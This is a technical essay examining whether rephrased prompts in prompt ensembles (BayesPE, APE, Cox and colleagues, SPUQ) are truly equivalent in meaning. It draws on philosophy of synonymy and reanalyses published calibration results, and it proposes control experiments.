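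The two questions about n are still a good pair for an ensemble, because an error-free model would answer both alike, while an actual model might get only one right. The bound on the model's error requires only that the prompts have the same correct answers, which is a weaker condition than having the same meaning. But a user can recognise sameness of meaning by reading the prompts, whereas showing that these two questions always have the same answer requires a proof that n and n² are always both even or both odd. For harder problems, the proof could be as difficult as the task itself.

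### Instructions and the outputs that comply

Many prompts are commands, such as "Classify the sentiment of the given Amazon review" from the BayesPE tutorial. A command has no answer, but an output can comply with it or not. One could call two instructions equivalent if, for every input, the same outputs comply with both. This command and the question "Would this reviewer recommend the product?" fail that test, because "positive" can comply with the command but doesn't answer the question. Even if the user matches "positive" with "yes" and "negative" with "no", the two prompts still fail on the mixed camera and kettle reviews.

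The definition also depends on what complying means. If any output in the right format complies, "Answer 'positive' or 'negative' according to the sentiment" is equivalent to "Answer 'positive' if the review is longer than 100 words and 'negative' otherwise". If only correct outputs comply, the definition again requires equivalent prompts to have the same correct answers.

Sameness of meaning is also hard to define when a task has many acceptable outputs. "Name a colour" and "Name a colour, for example mauve" permit the same outputs, but the example makes "mauve" a more natural choice. A model that answers "mauve" more often after the second instruction hasn't made an error. Equation 7 compares the probabilities of outputs, and knowing which outputs are permitted isn't enough to determine those probabilities.

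### The purpose of the task

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) distinguishes semantic equivalence from task equivalence. Its semantically equivalent sentences express the same proposition, while its task-equivalent prompts preserve "the underlying task or correct response" and can differ in framing. By the task standard, a shop that wants friendly reviews for its front page could use either question of the pair, but one that wants to know which customers will refer their friends needs the question about recommending.

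Quine (1951) makes a similar point about definitions in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. Two definitions can be interchangeable in every context that matters for some purpose, but they are not synonymous if they differ in other contexts.

Sameness of task is probably the most practical of these definitions, since users can state their purpose and other people can judge whether a prompt serves it. But a purpose usually concerns typical inputs, and confidence figures matter most for unusual ones. Suppose the correct answers to the two prompts differ for 2 percent of reviews, which a shop might well tolerate. A model gives the right answer to each prompt a probability of 0.99, as an error-free model would. The disagreement is then 0.64 on those reviews, close to the maximum of 0.69, and zero on all the others. An employee who checked the 2 percent of reviews with the most disagreement would find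 no mistakes.

### Doubts about synonymy itself

Around 1950, three American philosophers raised doubts about whether sameness of meaning is a clear notion at all.

Quine argued that attempts to explain synonymy are circular. An analytic statement is true because of what its words mean, such as "No bachelor is married". Replacing "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man" turns this into a logical truth, "No unmarried man is married". A dictionary can't explain what makes the two terms synonyms, because lexicographers only report synonymy that they believe already exists in people's usage.

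A more promising definition, that synonyms are terms one can exchange in any statement without changing whether it is true, is either too broad or circular, depending on the language. In a language that describes only how things are, it counts "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" as synonyms if every creature that has one has the other. Adding the word "necessarily" to the language would separate them, since creatures with hearts do not necessarily have kidneys. But "necessarily" here has to mean "analytically", and synonymy was supposed to explain analyticity.

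The circle affects the comparison of the camera and kettle reviews. The table relies on the assumption that a review can be positive without recommending the product. Someone could object that a review that tells readers not to buy the camera isn't positive, because a positive review is one that speaks in favour of the product. It is hard to say whether this is a disagreement about the word "positive" or about reviews. If Quine is right, there may be no fact that settles it, and so no fact that settles which situations to include when comparing two questions. Matching answers on a large collection of reviews would not settle it either, because "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to the same animals but differ in meaning. Quine still thinks such agreement is close enough to synonymy for most purposes.

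Nelson Goodman proposed a test of synonymy in 1949 that does not rely on necessity. *Nelson Goodman's 'Theory of Symbols'* explains that, under this test, two terms are synonymous only if they apply to the same things and the matching compounds formed from them also apply to the same things. "Unicorn" and "centaur" both apply to nothing, but "unicorn picture" and "centaur picture" apply to different pictures, so the terms differ in meaning. Goodman concluded that no two words pass the test. For example, the phrase "a film that is not a movie" is a description of a film but not of a movie, so even "film" and "movie" differ in meaning.

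*A reconception of meaning* argues that this proof fails because it in effect relies on contexts that quote the words, which Goodman did not allow. The paper would allow such contexts, and it treats synonymy as a matter of degree, with identical expressions as the limiting case. Goodman's conclusion fits language models rather well, because a model receives the exact words of a prompt and any change of wording can affect its output. But if equivalence required two prompts to be interchangeable for every purpose, a prompt would be equivalent only to itself.

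Benson Mates's 1950 argument concerns reports of belief. Suppose that "doctor" and "physician" are synonyms. Nobody doubts that whoever believes that doctors are happy believes that doctors are happy. But somebody might doubt that whoever believes that doctors are happy believes that physicians are happy. If anyone does, replacing the last "doctors" in the "Nobody doubts" sentence with "physicians" makes a true sentence false, even though the two words are synonyms.

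Saul Kripke was inclined to reply that such a doubter must be confused, so we can't take the doubter's words at face value. *Interpretative Modesty* (2018) disagrees. A person who knows that "doctor" and "physician" are synonyms can still mistakenly believe that someone who calls doctors happy and physicians unhappy is a normal speaker who means it. People can use a word competently even if they have false beliefs about what competent use involves.

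Prompts about people's attitudes can have the same problem. Suppose a reviewer of a medical textbook thinks that "physician" means a hospital doctor and writes, "Doctors should buy this, but physicians can skip it." The natural answer to "Would this reviewer recommend the book to doctors?" is yes, but it becomes no if the question says "physicians" instead. Replacing a word with a true synonym can therefore change the correct answer.

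### Approximate paraphrase

Many linguists accept that paraphrase is approximate. Bhagat and Hovy (2013) require only approximately the same meaning in different words, and list 25 kinds of change that produce such paraphrases in *What Is a Paraphrase?*. Changing a sentence from active to passive preserves the meaning almost exactly, but some of the other changes do not. For example, "The school said that their buses seat 40 students each" counts as a paraphrase of the same sentence with "cram in" instead of "seat", although "cram in" implies criticism. The list also allows replacing an event with its possible future effect, so "Google bought YouTube" can paraphrase "Google is in talks to buy YouTube". By that standard, the pair might also count as paraphrases, since a recommendation is a possible effect of a good opinion.

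Two annotators judged ten examples of each kind of change. They accepted 95 percent of synonym substitutions, 70 percent of replacements of an event with its effect, and 30 percent of swaps such as "the plane took off" for "the pilot took off". These figures are rough because each is based on 20 judgments. Bhagat and Hovy suggest that the usefulness of a paraphrase depends on the application. An ensemble is a demanding application because small changes matter on borderline inputs.

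### How small changes add up

Strict equivalence is transitive, so if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Kuhn and colleagues use this to save time by comparing each new answer with only one member of each group of equivalent answers. Approximate equivalence is not transitive. Bhagat and Hovy list both "Google must buy YouTube" and "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" as paraphrases of "Google bought YouTube", but the first two are not paraphrases of each other, because a company that must buy another may not have started talks.

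A chain of small rewordings also leads from one question of the pair to the other (the reviews are invented):

| Wording | A review whose answer could differ from the line above |
|---|---|
| Is this review positive or negative? | |
| Is the reviewer's opinion of the product positive or negative? | "The kettle broke, but the shop's service was wonderful." |
| Does the reviewer think the product is good? | "Nothing special, but it has never let me down." |
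| Does the reviewer think the product is worth buying? | "A superb lens at three times a fair price." |
| Would this reviewer recommend the product? | "Worth every penny to me, but most people would find it too complicated." |

Many people would accept each step, but the last question differs in meaning from the first. After one more step, to "Should people buy this product?", the question is no longer about the reviewer.

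If each step changes the correct answer for at most 2 percent of reviews, the four steps together change it for at most 8 percent, because a review whose correct answer differs between the first and last prompts must have changed answer at some step. An ensemble made by rephrasing earlier rephrasings can therefore drift far from the original prompt even if every step passes a check. Comparing every rephrasing with the original is safer, because if each differs from it on at most 2 percent of reviews, any two rephrasings differ on at most 4 percent.

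Similarity scores allow the same drift. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way. If the first and second wordings score 0.9, and so do the second and third, the first and third can score as low as 0.62. After four such steps, the score between the first and last wordings can be negative. A stricter threshold reduces the drift but also leaves less variety among the wordings.

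### What similarity and entailment scores miss

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested several scores on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. In one set, each pair was a correct answer and a copy with only the key fact changed, such as "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid". An embedding model gave these contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91.

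Entailment models had the opposite problem. They gave an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. The average was 0.27 for full sentences paired with a bare answer such as "Paris". Kuhn and colleagues found that such a model was more than 92 percent accurate, but they tested it on a sample of ordinary generated answers, which were probably more alike in form.

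These tests compared answers, so the results may not carry over to prompts. If they do, a user who relied on embeddings could put "Is this review positive?" and "Is this review negative?" in the same ensemble. A user who relied on entailment could lose good rewordings only because they are longer than the original.

Hoche and colleagues propose factual equivalence instead: two answers are equivalent if they state the same fact in reply to the question. They sampled many answers from a language model, had a judge model mark each one as correct or incorrect, and trained an encoder on the results. The training treats two correct answers to a question as equivalent, and a correct and an incorrect one as different. Existing uncertainty methods did better with this encoder in 120 of 126 comparisons. The best combination had an average AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest earlier method.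 However, the training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same, which is false for "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", since Sterling Holloway and Scarlett Johansson are both correct.

By analogy, two prompts would be equivalent if they asked for the same fact. The two questions about the review would then not be equivalent, since one is about its tone and the other is about the reviewer's advice. But training a model to recognise equivalent prompts would be harder than it was for answers, because two different questions can share a correct answer on nearly every input. The training data would need enough reviews like those of the camera and the kettle, and someone would have to know the correct answers to both questions for each review.

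## Automatic rephrasing and APE in the Bayesian Prompt Ensembles experiments

BayesPE's theory requires prompts that satisfy Equation 7, which nobody can check directly. Tonolini and colleagues instead told a language model to keep the meaning when it reworded an instruction, and they concluded that the resulting prompts were "a good enough approximation" for good calibration. The ensembles often had better confidence figures than single prompts, but much of that improvement could also occur with prompts that differ in meaning.

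### Writing the prompts

For each of ten classification tasks, the researchers wrote one instruction, such as "Is the following Youtube comment spam?", without testing it on data. They then told GPT-3.5-turbo to rephrase it "such that the meaning remains unchanged". For each further version, they gave the model the original and all the versions so far, and asked for one more with the same meaning as the original. They collected ten prompts per task and edited none of them.

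Showing the model the original every time limits the drift that can build up when a model rephrases its own rephrasings. But each new version must differ from a growing list of earlier ones, which may push later versions further from the original. The instruction to keep the meaning was the only safeguard, since the researchers did not measure equivalence afterwards.

Every prompt also contained a numbered list of the class words. A model given a review followed by "positive" and "negative" can probably infer the task even if the instruction is badly worded. The list therefore makes the ensemble less sensitive to poor rephrasings, but also makes the experiments a weaker test of whether the rephrasing worked.

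### The hundred experiments

The researchers tested five open models from 2023: two sizes of Falcon, two of MPT, and Mistral 7B. The tasks covered sentiment, topic, spam detection and relations between sentences. Each model did each task both zero-shot, with only an instruction and an input, and few-shot, with five labelled examples added to the prompt. There were 100 experiments in total. Each used five of the ten prompts, 50 validation examples and 200 test examples, and the researchers repeated it ten times with new draws.

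*Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* compares BayesPE with an equal-weight ensemble and with the single prompt that had the best validation accuracy. The baseline was one prompt drawn at random. In the table, a method counts as tied with the best if it was not significantly worse.

| Method | Average change in ECE | Average change in AUC | Best or tied on ECE | Best or tied on NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight ensemble | −20.0% | −3.9% | 55 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
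| Best single prompt | −26.3% | +15.8% | 62 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| BayesPE | −32.1% | +23.7% | 83 of 100 | 96 of 100 |

AUC here probably measures how well the probabilities separate the classes, as is usual for classifiers, and not how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC of confidence).

The average changes are hard to reconcile with the detailed results in the same paper. Averaging the percentage change in mean ECE over the 100 experiments gives a reduction of about 6 percent for equal weights and 17 percent for BayesPE. The same calculation for AUC gives BayesPE a gain of about 2 percent, most of it from spam detection in text messages. For BayesPE, these changes are in the same direction as the paper's averages but much smaller.

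The few-shot results also mix two kinds of variation, because each prompt came with its own random set of labelled examples. Only the zero-shot experiments isolate the effect of wording. In those 50 experiments, equal averaging had a lower ECE than a random prompt in 26, a higher one in 22, and the same in two, so averaging over rephrasings alone reduced ECE only about half the time. In the few-shot experiments, equal averaging had a lower ECE in 37 and a higher one in 12. BayesPE did better in the zero-shot experiments, with a lower ECE in 39 of the 50, but its weights come from labelled data and can suppress a prompt that performs badly.

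A method can also improve calibration but still leave it poor. BayesPE's ECE was below 0.1 in 31 of the 100 experiments and above 0.2 in 47. On SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, the smaller Falcon model had an ECE of 0.68 with every method. A classifier that guessed among three classes with complete confidence would have an ECE of about 0.67. Rewording the prompt does not improve calibration if the model is equally overconfident under every wording.

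### Rewording, examples and the order of the options

In a separate test, Tonolini and colleagues compared three ways of making the prompts differ. They ran Mistral 7B on Yahoo Answers, a task with ten topics, and used ten few-shot prompts in each ensemble. The first version varied only the wording of the instruction, the second also gave each prompt its own labelled examples, and the third also varied the order of the answer options.

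| What varied | ECE, random prompt | ECE, equal weights | ECE, BayesPE | NLL, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.158 | 0.092 | 0.081 | 2.089 |
| Wording and examples | 0.213 | 0.088 | 0.080 | 2.073 |
| Wording, examples and option order | 0.222 | 0.084 | 0.081 | 2.035 |

Rewording alone achieved most of the improvement here, whereas the zero-shot results were mixed. Changing the examples and reordering the options, with the instruction unchanged, reduced the equal-weight ensemble's ECE only from 0.092 to 0.084.

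The researchers report that BayesPE reduced ECE by 48 to 63 percent compared with a random prompt. The reduction grew with more varied prompts because the random prompt got worse, while BayesPE's own ECE hardly changed across the three versions. The researchers interpret this stability as a sign that BayesPE depends less than other methods on how the prompts were made. If so, its ECE is also a poor way to detect whether the prompts were equivalent.

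### How APE finds an instruction

The second source of prompts was Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, presented as a search for the instruction that works best. It needs labelled examples and a language model, and proceeds as follows:

1. **Proposal.** The language model sees a few inputs with their correct outputs and proposes an instruction that could have led to them. Repeating this gives a pool of candidates, 50 by default.
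2. **Scoring.** The model that will do the task runs each candidate on a random subset of the labelled examples. The score is either the share of correct answers or the log probability of the correct answers.
3. **Filtering.** APE drops candidates with low scores and tests the others on more examples.
4. **Resampling (optional).** A language model writes variants of the best candidates, which then go through scoring and filtering.
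5. **Selection.** APE returns the candidate with the highest score.

On each of 24 small language tasks, the selected instructions did at least as well as human-written ones. Their average score over the middle half of the tasks was 0.810, against 0.749 for the human-written instructions. Resampling added little, so the researchers left it out by default.

Without resampling, APE infers each instruction from examples rather than rephrasing an existing one, so two candidates may have nothing in common except that both fit the examples. Suppose the examples are five product reviews in which every happy customer also recommends the product. "Say whether the review is positive" and "Say whether the reviewer recommends the product" both fit, and their answers differ only for reviews like those of the camera and the kettle. If 2 percent of reviews are like this, a random set of 100 labelled examples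 contains none of them about 13 percent of the time. When it does contain some, it usually has only a few, and a small difference in how well the model responds to each wording can outweigh their effect.

Proposals can also be wrong. On one of the harder tasks, half of the instructions from the best model that Zhou and colleagues tested were off-topic and performed poorly. Scoring removes most such failures, but it also favours instructions that score higher because their meaning has changed. When Zhou and colleagues scored instructions by how truthful the resulting answers were, APE selected some that led to answers such as "No comment", which are very truthful but contain little information. An instruction that allows the model to decline is not equivalent to one that asks it to answer.

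Even when APE resamples by asking for similar instructions, it does not check whether the variants mean the same thing. It selects them by score, like all the other candidates.

### APE prompts in an ensemble

Tonolini and colleagues ran APE 90 times for each of three tasks and kept the 30 instructions that gave the correct validation labels the highest log-likelihood. They drew ten of these at random for each ensemble and repeated the draw ten times. They used Mistral 7B without examples in the prompt, and had 100 validation and 400 test examples.

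| Task | Measure | Random APE prompt | Equal weights | Best single prompt | BayesPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Reviews | NLL | 0.212 | 0.192 | 0.180 | 0.187 |
| | ECE | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| DBPedia 14 | NLL | 0.850 | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.696 |
| | ECE | 0.047 | 0.057 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Yahoo Answers | NLL | 2.327 | 2.186 | 2.210 | 2.151 |
| | ECE | 0.126 | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.090 |

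Equal averaging reduced NLL on all three tasks. It left ECE almost unchanged on Amazon Reviews, improved it on Yahoo Answers, and worsened it on DBPedia, where the model sorts encyclopedia descriptions into 14 categories. The best single prompt had the lowest ECE on Amazon Reviews and DBPedia, slightly below BayesPE's.

This was a favourable setting. Mistral 7B was the best calibrated of the five models in the main experiments, accounting for 13 of the 31 cases in which BayesPE's ECE was below 0.1. The experiment also relied heavily on labelled examples, using the same validation set to refine the prompts, choose 30 of the 90, and set BayesPE's weights.

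Bayesian Prompt Ensembles describes APE as refining the initial prompts, which suggests that the experiments used something like APE's resampling step. If so, the prompts for a task all came from the same original and were more likely to be equivalent than prompts that APE had inferred separately from examples.

The APE prompts seem to have differed from one another more than the rephrasings did. The reduction in NLL from averaging is a rough measure of how much the members' predictions vary. On the three tasks, the reductions were 0.020, 0.132 and 0.141 with APE prompts, and 0.001, 0.041 and 0.051 with GPT-3.5-turbo's rephrasings, using the same model zero-shot in both cases. The APE ensembles had ten members instead of five, but this accounts for only a small part of the difference. For the Brier score, whose gain is easy to calculate, five random members achieve on average 80 percent of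 the gain of an infinitely large ensemble, and ten achieve 90 percent. The extra variation could mean that APE's prompts exposed more of the model's errors, or that they differed more in meaning.

### Prompt optimisers since APE

Most later optimisers also select for performance. *How Confident Is the First Token?* (2026) notes that most optimise only for accuracy and ignore calibration, and it proposes a confidence measure to guide the choice of prompt.

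In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) add calibration to both the feedback and the selection. A language model runs the current prompt on a whole set of examples, receives a report on recurring mistakes and misplaced confidence, and rewrites the prompt. They also add confidence feedback to GEPA, an existing optimiser. Across three reasoning tasks and four optimising models, the Brier score of GPT-4.1's stated confidence improved in 23 of 24 cases and stayed the same in the other.

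Some of this is due to better accuracy, which also lowers the Brier score. With GPT-5 as the optimiser, accuracy on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, rose from 55.5 to 68.4 percent, and the Brier score fell from 0.438 to 0.241. Always reporting complete confidence would give a Brier score equal to the error rate, which fell from 0.445 to 0.316. The actual Brier score was barely below the error rate with the original prompt but clearly below it with the final one, so the confidence figures must also have become more informative.

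These optimisers still do not produce equivalent prompts, because they revise a prompt to correct particular mistakes. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that the prompts often grew longer during revision. An ensemble of successive versions would combine prompts that give the model different amounts of guidance. A calibration score penalises unwarranted confidence, but it does not show whether two prompts mean the same thing.

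Agreement between prompts does not reliably indicate correctness in newer models either. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) used five prompt formulations to test whether language models can judge if one variable directly causes another. No formulation had the best calibration across all models and datasets, and how well agreement among the five matched accuracy also depended on the model and dataset. Some of the formulations differed in more than wording. One asked the model to reason step by step. For a small Gemma model, this reduced ECE on three datasets but did not consistently improve AUROC.

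### What averaging improves whatever the prompts mean

By Jensen's inequality, as the first section explained, an ensemble's NLL is never higher than the average NLL of its prompts, which is the expected NLL of a prompt drawn at random. This is true whatever the prompts mean. The Brier score has the same guarantee, and one can calculate the gain exactly. With y equal to 1 if a class is correct and 0 if it is not, and pᵢ the probability that prompt i gives to that class,

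(1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The last term is the variance of the predictions. It is never negative, and it does not depend on why the predictions vary.

A difference in meaning can therefore make the gain look larger. The table uses invented numbers for the enthusiastic horror film review from the first section. The correct label is "positive", and "yes" counts as "positive".

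| Prompts | Probability of "positive" | Average NLL of the prompts | NLL of the ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ways of asking whether the review is positive | 0.98 and 0.90 | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Is it positive? Would the reviewer recommend the film to a family? | 0.98 and 0.05 | 1.508 | 0.664 | 0.844 |

Averaging gains almost nothing for the equivalent pair and a great deal for the second pair, even though the second ensemble is far worse than the good prompt in it. An experiment that compares an ensemble with a randomly drawn prompt would therefore make the second pair look more successful.

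Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, extend the argument to the size of the ensemble. They prove that for a convex loss, such as NLL or the Brier score, removing a random member never lowers the expected loss of the averaged prediction. They prove this without assuming anything about the members, which can differ widely. Tonolini and colleagues found that the NLL of an equal-weight ensemble fell as they increased the number of randomly chosen prompts from one to ten. This decrease should be expected whether or not the prompts are equivalent.

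Equal averaging had a lower NLL than the random prompt in 91 of the 100 main experiments. The other nine are consistent with the inequality, which compares the ensemble with the average over all its members. The researchers drew only one prompt in each repetition, and sometimes the drawn prompts were better than average.

Accuracy has no such guarantee. Mattei and Garreau show that, under certain conditions, adding members to an ensemble eventually makes it more accurate on inputs where its average prediction tends towards the right class and less accurate on inputs where it tends towards a wrong one.

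ECE has no guarantee either, and can get worse even when NLL and accuracy both improve. Suppose three prompts for a two-class task always give their chosen class a probability of 0.9, and each is right on 90 percent of inputs, so all three are perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that no two are wrong on the same input. On 70 percent of inputs, all three are right, and the average gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. On the other 30 percent, one prompt is wrong, and the average gives the correct class 0.63. The ensemble is right on every input, and NLL falls from 0.325 to 0.211, but ECE rises from 0 to 0.18 because the ensemble is underconfident.

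Averaging has this effect because it never raises confidence above the members' average, where confidence is the highest probability in a prediction. ECE therefore tends to fall if the single prompts are overconfident and to rise if they are already well calibrated. This may be why averaging did not help on Amazon Reviews, where a random APE prompt already had an ECE of 0.029. A lower ECE is weak evidence that the prompts are equivalent, because any disagreement between prompts reduces an overconfident model's confidence, even if the prompts differ in meaning.

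### Prompts that work with the wrong meaning

An earlier experiment, in *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, improved calibration with prompts that often failed to keep the original meaning. It started from 12,500 facts in 25 relations, with one handwritten question for each relation. A program turned each question into 30 prompts by replacing words with synonyms, translating the question into one of five other languages and back, or deleting common words. The ensemble added up the probabilities of identical answers.

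Some of the prompts were nonsense. Synonym replacement turned "Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?" into "Accordingly is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?", and translation through Japanese produced a question about "the goodly places". The original question got the right answer, Heidelberg, but only four of the 30 prompts did, while seven got Erlangen, which became the ensemble's answer. The paper compares calibration for T5, and it still improved for all four sizes of the model. High-confidence answers became more reliable, perhaps because a model that has learned a fact well is more likely to give the same answer when the wording is garbled.

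Better paraphrases helped accuracy, while calibration improved even with poor ones. When GPT-3 wrote the paraphrases and the researchers left out one relation that was especially hard to paraphrase, the ensemble was more accurate than the original question for three of the four T5 models. With the simpler methods, it was more accurate for only two of the four. Across all seven models tested with those methods, the ensemble raised accuracy for three and lowered it for four.

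In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) deliberately included wrong instructions for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates, including proper instructions, instructions for a different task, and irrelevant sentences. T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, was right 78 percent of the time both when asked "Are we justified in saying" the second sentence and when asked whether the text was grammatically correct. If it had judged grammar, it would have scored 52.7 percent, because all the sentences were grammatical. It still scored 72 percent with a template containing a complaint about inflections in Middle English.

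The answer words mattered more than the instruction. Swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" reduced the median accuracy of ALBERT, a smaller model, by 22 points when it was trained on 32 examples. This supports the suspicion that the list of class words in the BayesPE prompts could compensate for a faulty instruction.

An error-free model would answer a question about grammar differently from one about what follows from a sentence, so the two are not equivalent. But a method that selects or weights prompts by their performance would have treated the two templates for T0++ as equally good. When given no examples, T0++ was the only model tested that did significantly better with proper instructions than with every kind of faulty instruction. Current models follow instructions much more closely, so they would probably do worse with a misleading prompt, and selection by score should catch more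 misleading prompts. It would still miss prompts whose correct answers differ only on rare inputs.

### The missing control

The claim that rephrasings were good enough is reasonable if it means that BayesPE improved on a random prompt despite imperfect equivalence. The experiments do not show that the prompts came close to satisfying Equation 7, because Tonolini and colleagues did not measure equivalence or compare the rephrasings with an ensemble of deliberately different prompts.

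Such a control would take few resources to run. For Amazon Reviews, one ensemble could consist of five rephrasings of the sentiment question. Another could use different questions, such as whether the reviewer recommends the product, would buy it again or gave it more than three stars, with each answer matched to "positive" or "negative". Both would use the same model, the same validation set and prompts of similar individual accuracy, so that worse prompts could not explain a difference in calibration. If the second ensemble were calibrated just as well, good calibration would not be evidence of equivalence. If it were clearly worse calibrated, that would support the claim about rephrasings.

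A further test could compare the ensemble with a single prompt whose confidence has been lowered until its average matches the ensemble's. If the ensemble did no better than this adjusted prompt, its lower ECE would come from a general reduction in confidence, not from disagreement among its prompts on inputs that are difficult for the model.

Even these controls would not test the bound on the model's error. The quantity in the bound is the disagreement between prompts, which none of the calibration measures in the BayesPE experiments use. They all use the averaged prediction instead.

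## Averaging over rephrased questions and robot instructions

BayesPE rewords the task instruction and leaves the input unchanged. A factual question has no separate instruction, so an ensemble has to reword the question itself. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that answers to several rewordings of a question predict errors better than the same number of answers to one wording. They conclude that the rewordings reveal how uncertain the model is about the question's meaning. But rewordings could also help by exposing ambiguous questions or adding noise to an overconfident model, and neither effect requires the rewordings to mean the same thing.

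### A response distribution for a meaning

"Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" have the same answer. A language model learns from sequences of words, so it may still answer them differently, which Cox and colleagues regard as overfitting to the wording. They define the model's response distribution for a meaning *c* as the equal average over its *m* wordings:

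Q(c) = (1/m) Σᵢ Q(tᵢ)

Here Q(tᵢ) is the distribution of the model's answers to wording tᵢ. The formula describes an equal-weight prompt ensemble. The method estimates the average by sampling a few answers to each wording and pooling them, so it does not need the model's probabilities.

To measure how much the pooled answers vary, the researchers turn each answer into a point in space, with similar answers close together, and add up the variance over all dimensions. Unlike entropy, this does not require a decision about whether two answers count as the same. The total splits exactly into two parts:

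total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between the wordings' averages

In an invented example, a model answers each of two wordings of a question three times. It gives the correct answer, Campbell-Bannerman, all three times to the first wording, but only once to the second, where it says "Asquith" twice. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the total variance is 0.222. The variance is 0 within the first wording and 0.222 within the second, which averages 0.111. The wordings' average scores are 1 and 0.333, and the variance between them is the remaining 0.111.

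Cox and colleagues interpret the part of the variation in answers that comes from rewording the question as model uncertainty. This is correct only if the rewordings do not narrow the question in different ways. The clarifications used by Hou and colleagues narrow it in different ways on purpose.

### Results with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

The researchers used the first 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which trivia enthusiasts wrote, and the first 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They kept the number of answers per question fixed and varied how many wordings those answers came from. GPT-3.5 graded the answers. The table gives the AUROC of the total variance, as a percentage, for 12 answers per question.

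| Wordings × answers to each | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | Llama 2 Chat, TriviaQA | Llama 2 Chat, Natural Questions | Llama 2 Base, TriviaQA | Llama 2 Base, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 83.5 | 69.2 | 79.2 | 68.1 | 87.5 | 77.8 |
| 2 × 6 | 85.0 | 70.2 | 81.8 | 71.1 | 87.8 | 78.3 |
| 3 × 4 | 86.4 | 70.8 | 82.8 | 71.6 | 88.1 | 78.1 |
| 4 × 3 | 87.4 | 71.1 | 82.5 | 72.9 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
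| 6 × 2 | 86.4 | 72.0 | 83.6 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 77.9 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 rose from 83.5 with one wording to 87.4 with four. With six it fell to 86.4, a drop about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Adding wordings also helped more than adding answers, since six answers to six wordings reached 84.9, more than 12 answers to one wording. Llama 2 Chat gained 4.4 points on TriviaQA and 5.0 on Natural Questions. The base Llama 2 model, which had no training on human feedback, barely changed, but it was already better with one wording than the chat model was with six.

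These models are several generations old, so the size of the gains may not carry over to current ones. Cox and colleagues also call AUROC a measure of calibration, although it measures only ranking. A variance must be converted into a probability before it can be compared with accuracy.

### The prompt sensitivity ratio

Cox and colleagues also report the share of the total variance that lies between wordings, which they call the prompt sensitivity ratio. With *n* answers per wording, they expect even a model unaffected by wording to score about 1/*n*, because averages of a few random answers differ by chance. Llama 2 Chat scored higher than the base model in every setting, which the researchers take as evidence that training on human feedback makes models more sensitive to wording.

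Some of this difference may come from the formula. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds a small constant to the variance between wordings and twice that constant to the total. A question that gets the same answer all 12 times therefore has a ratio of one half, even though the wording made no difference. If the published figures are averages over questions, a model that ignores the wording and gives constant answers to half of the questions would score 33 percent with two wordings, the average of 50 for those questions and 16.7 for the rest. This is close to the 34.0 percent that Llama 2 Base scored on TriviaQA.

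Training on human feedback tends to make a model's answers less varied, so constant answers could raise the chat model's ratio more than the base model's. With six wordings and two answers to each, constant answers should make no difference, because the expected score of an insensitive model is then also 50 percent. In that setting, the chat model's ratio was only 0.7 points higher than the base model's on TriviaQA and 1.2 points higher on Natural Questions, compared with 4.0 and 6.6 points with two wordings. If the gap reflected a real difference in sensitivity, it should have shrunk much less.

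### Why the average is a stipulation

Cox and colleagues call the equal average the model's true response distribution for the meaning, and support this with a theorem about rotations of a circle. They give each wording an arc of equal length. A point that repeatedly moves by the same irrational fraction of the circle visits every arc equally often in the long run, so averaging over its visits gives the equal average. This proves that uniform sampling converges on the equal average, but Cox and colleagues assume the equal arcs, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer them to unequal ones.

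Unequal weights are just as reasonable. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 to the wording that 90 percent of people use, and with probability 0.3 to each of two clumsier wordings that 5 percent use. The equal average is 0.50, but weighting by use gives 0.84. An experiment on the model could show which average is more useful, for example for predicting errors, but not which is the model's true distribution for the meaning. In practice the weights also depend on the program that writes the rephrasings, because five near-copies of one wording count five times.

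Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, weight each rephrasing by its similarity to the original question, so that bad paraphrases matter less. Their confidence score measures how closely the answers to the rephrasings match the answer to the original, weighted by these similarities. Across five models and four question-answering datasets, the method's ECE was on average about half that of earlier methods, with settings tuned on 30 labelled examples. The method varied the sampling temperature (the randomness of the model's word choice) as well as the wording, so the improvement is not due to rephrasing alone.

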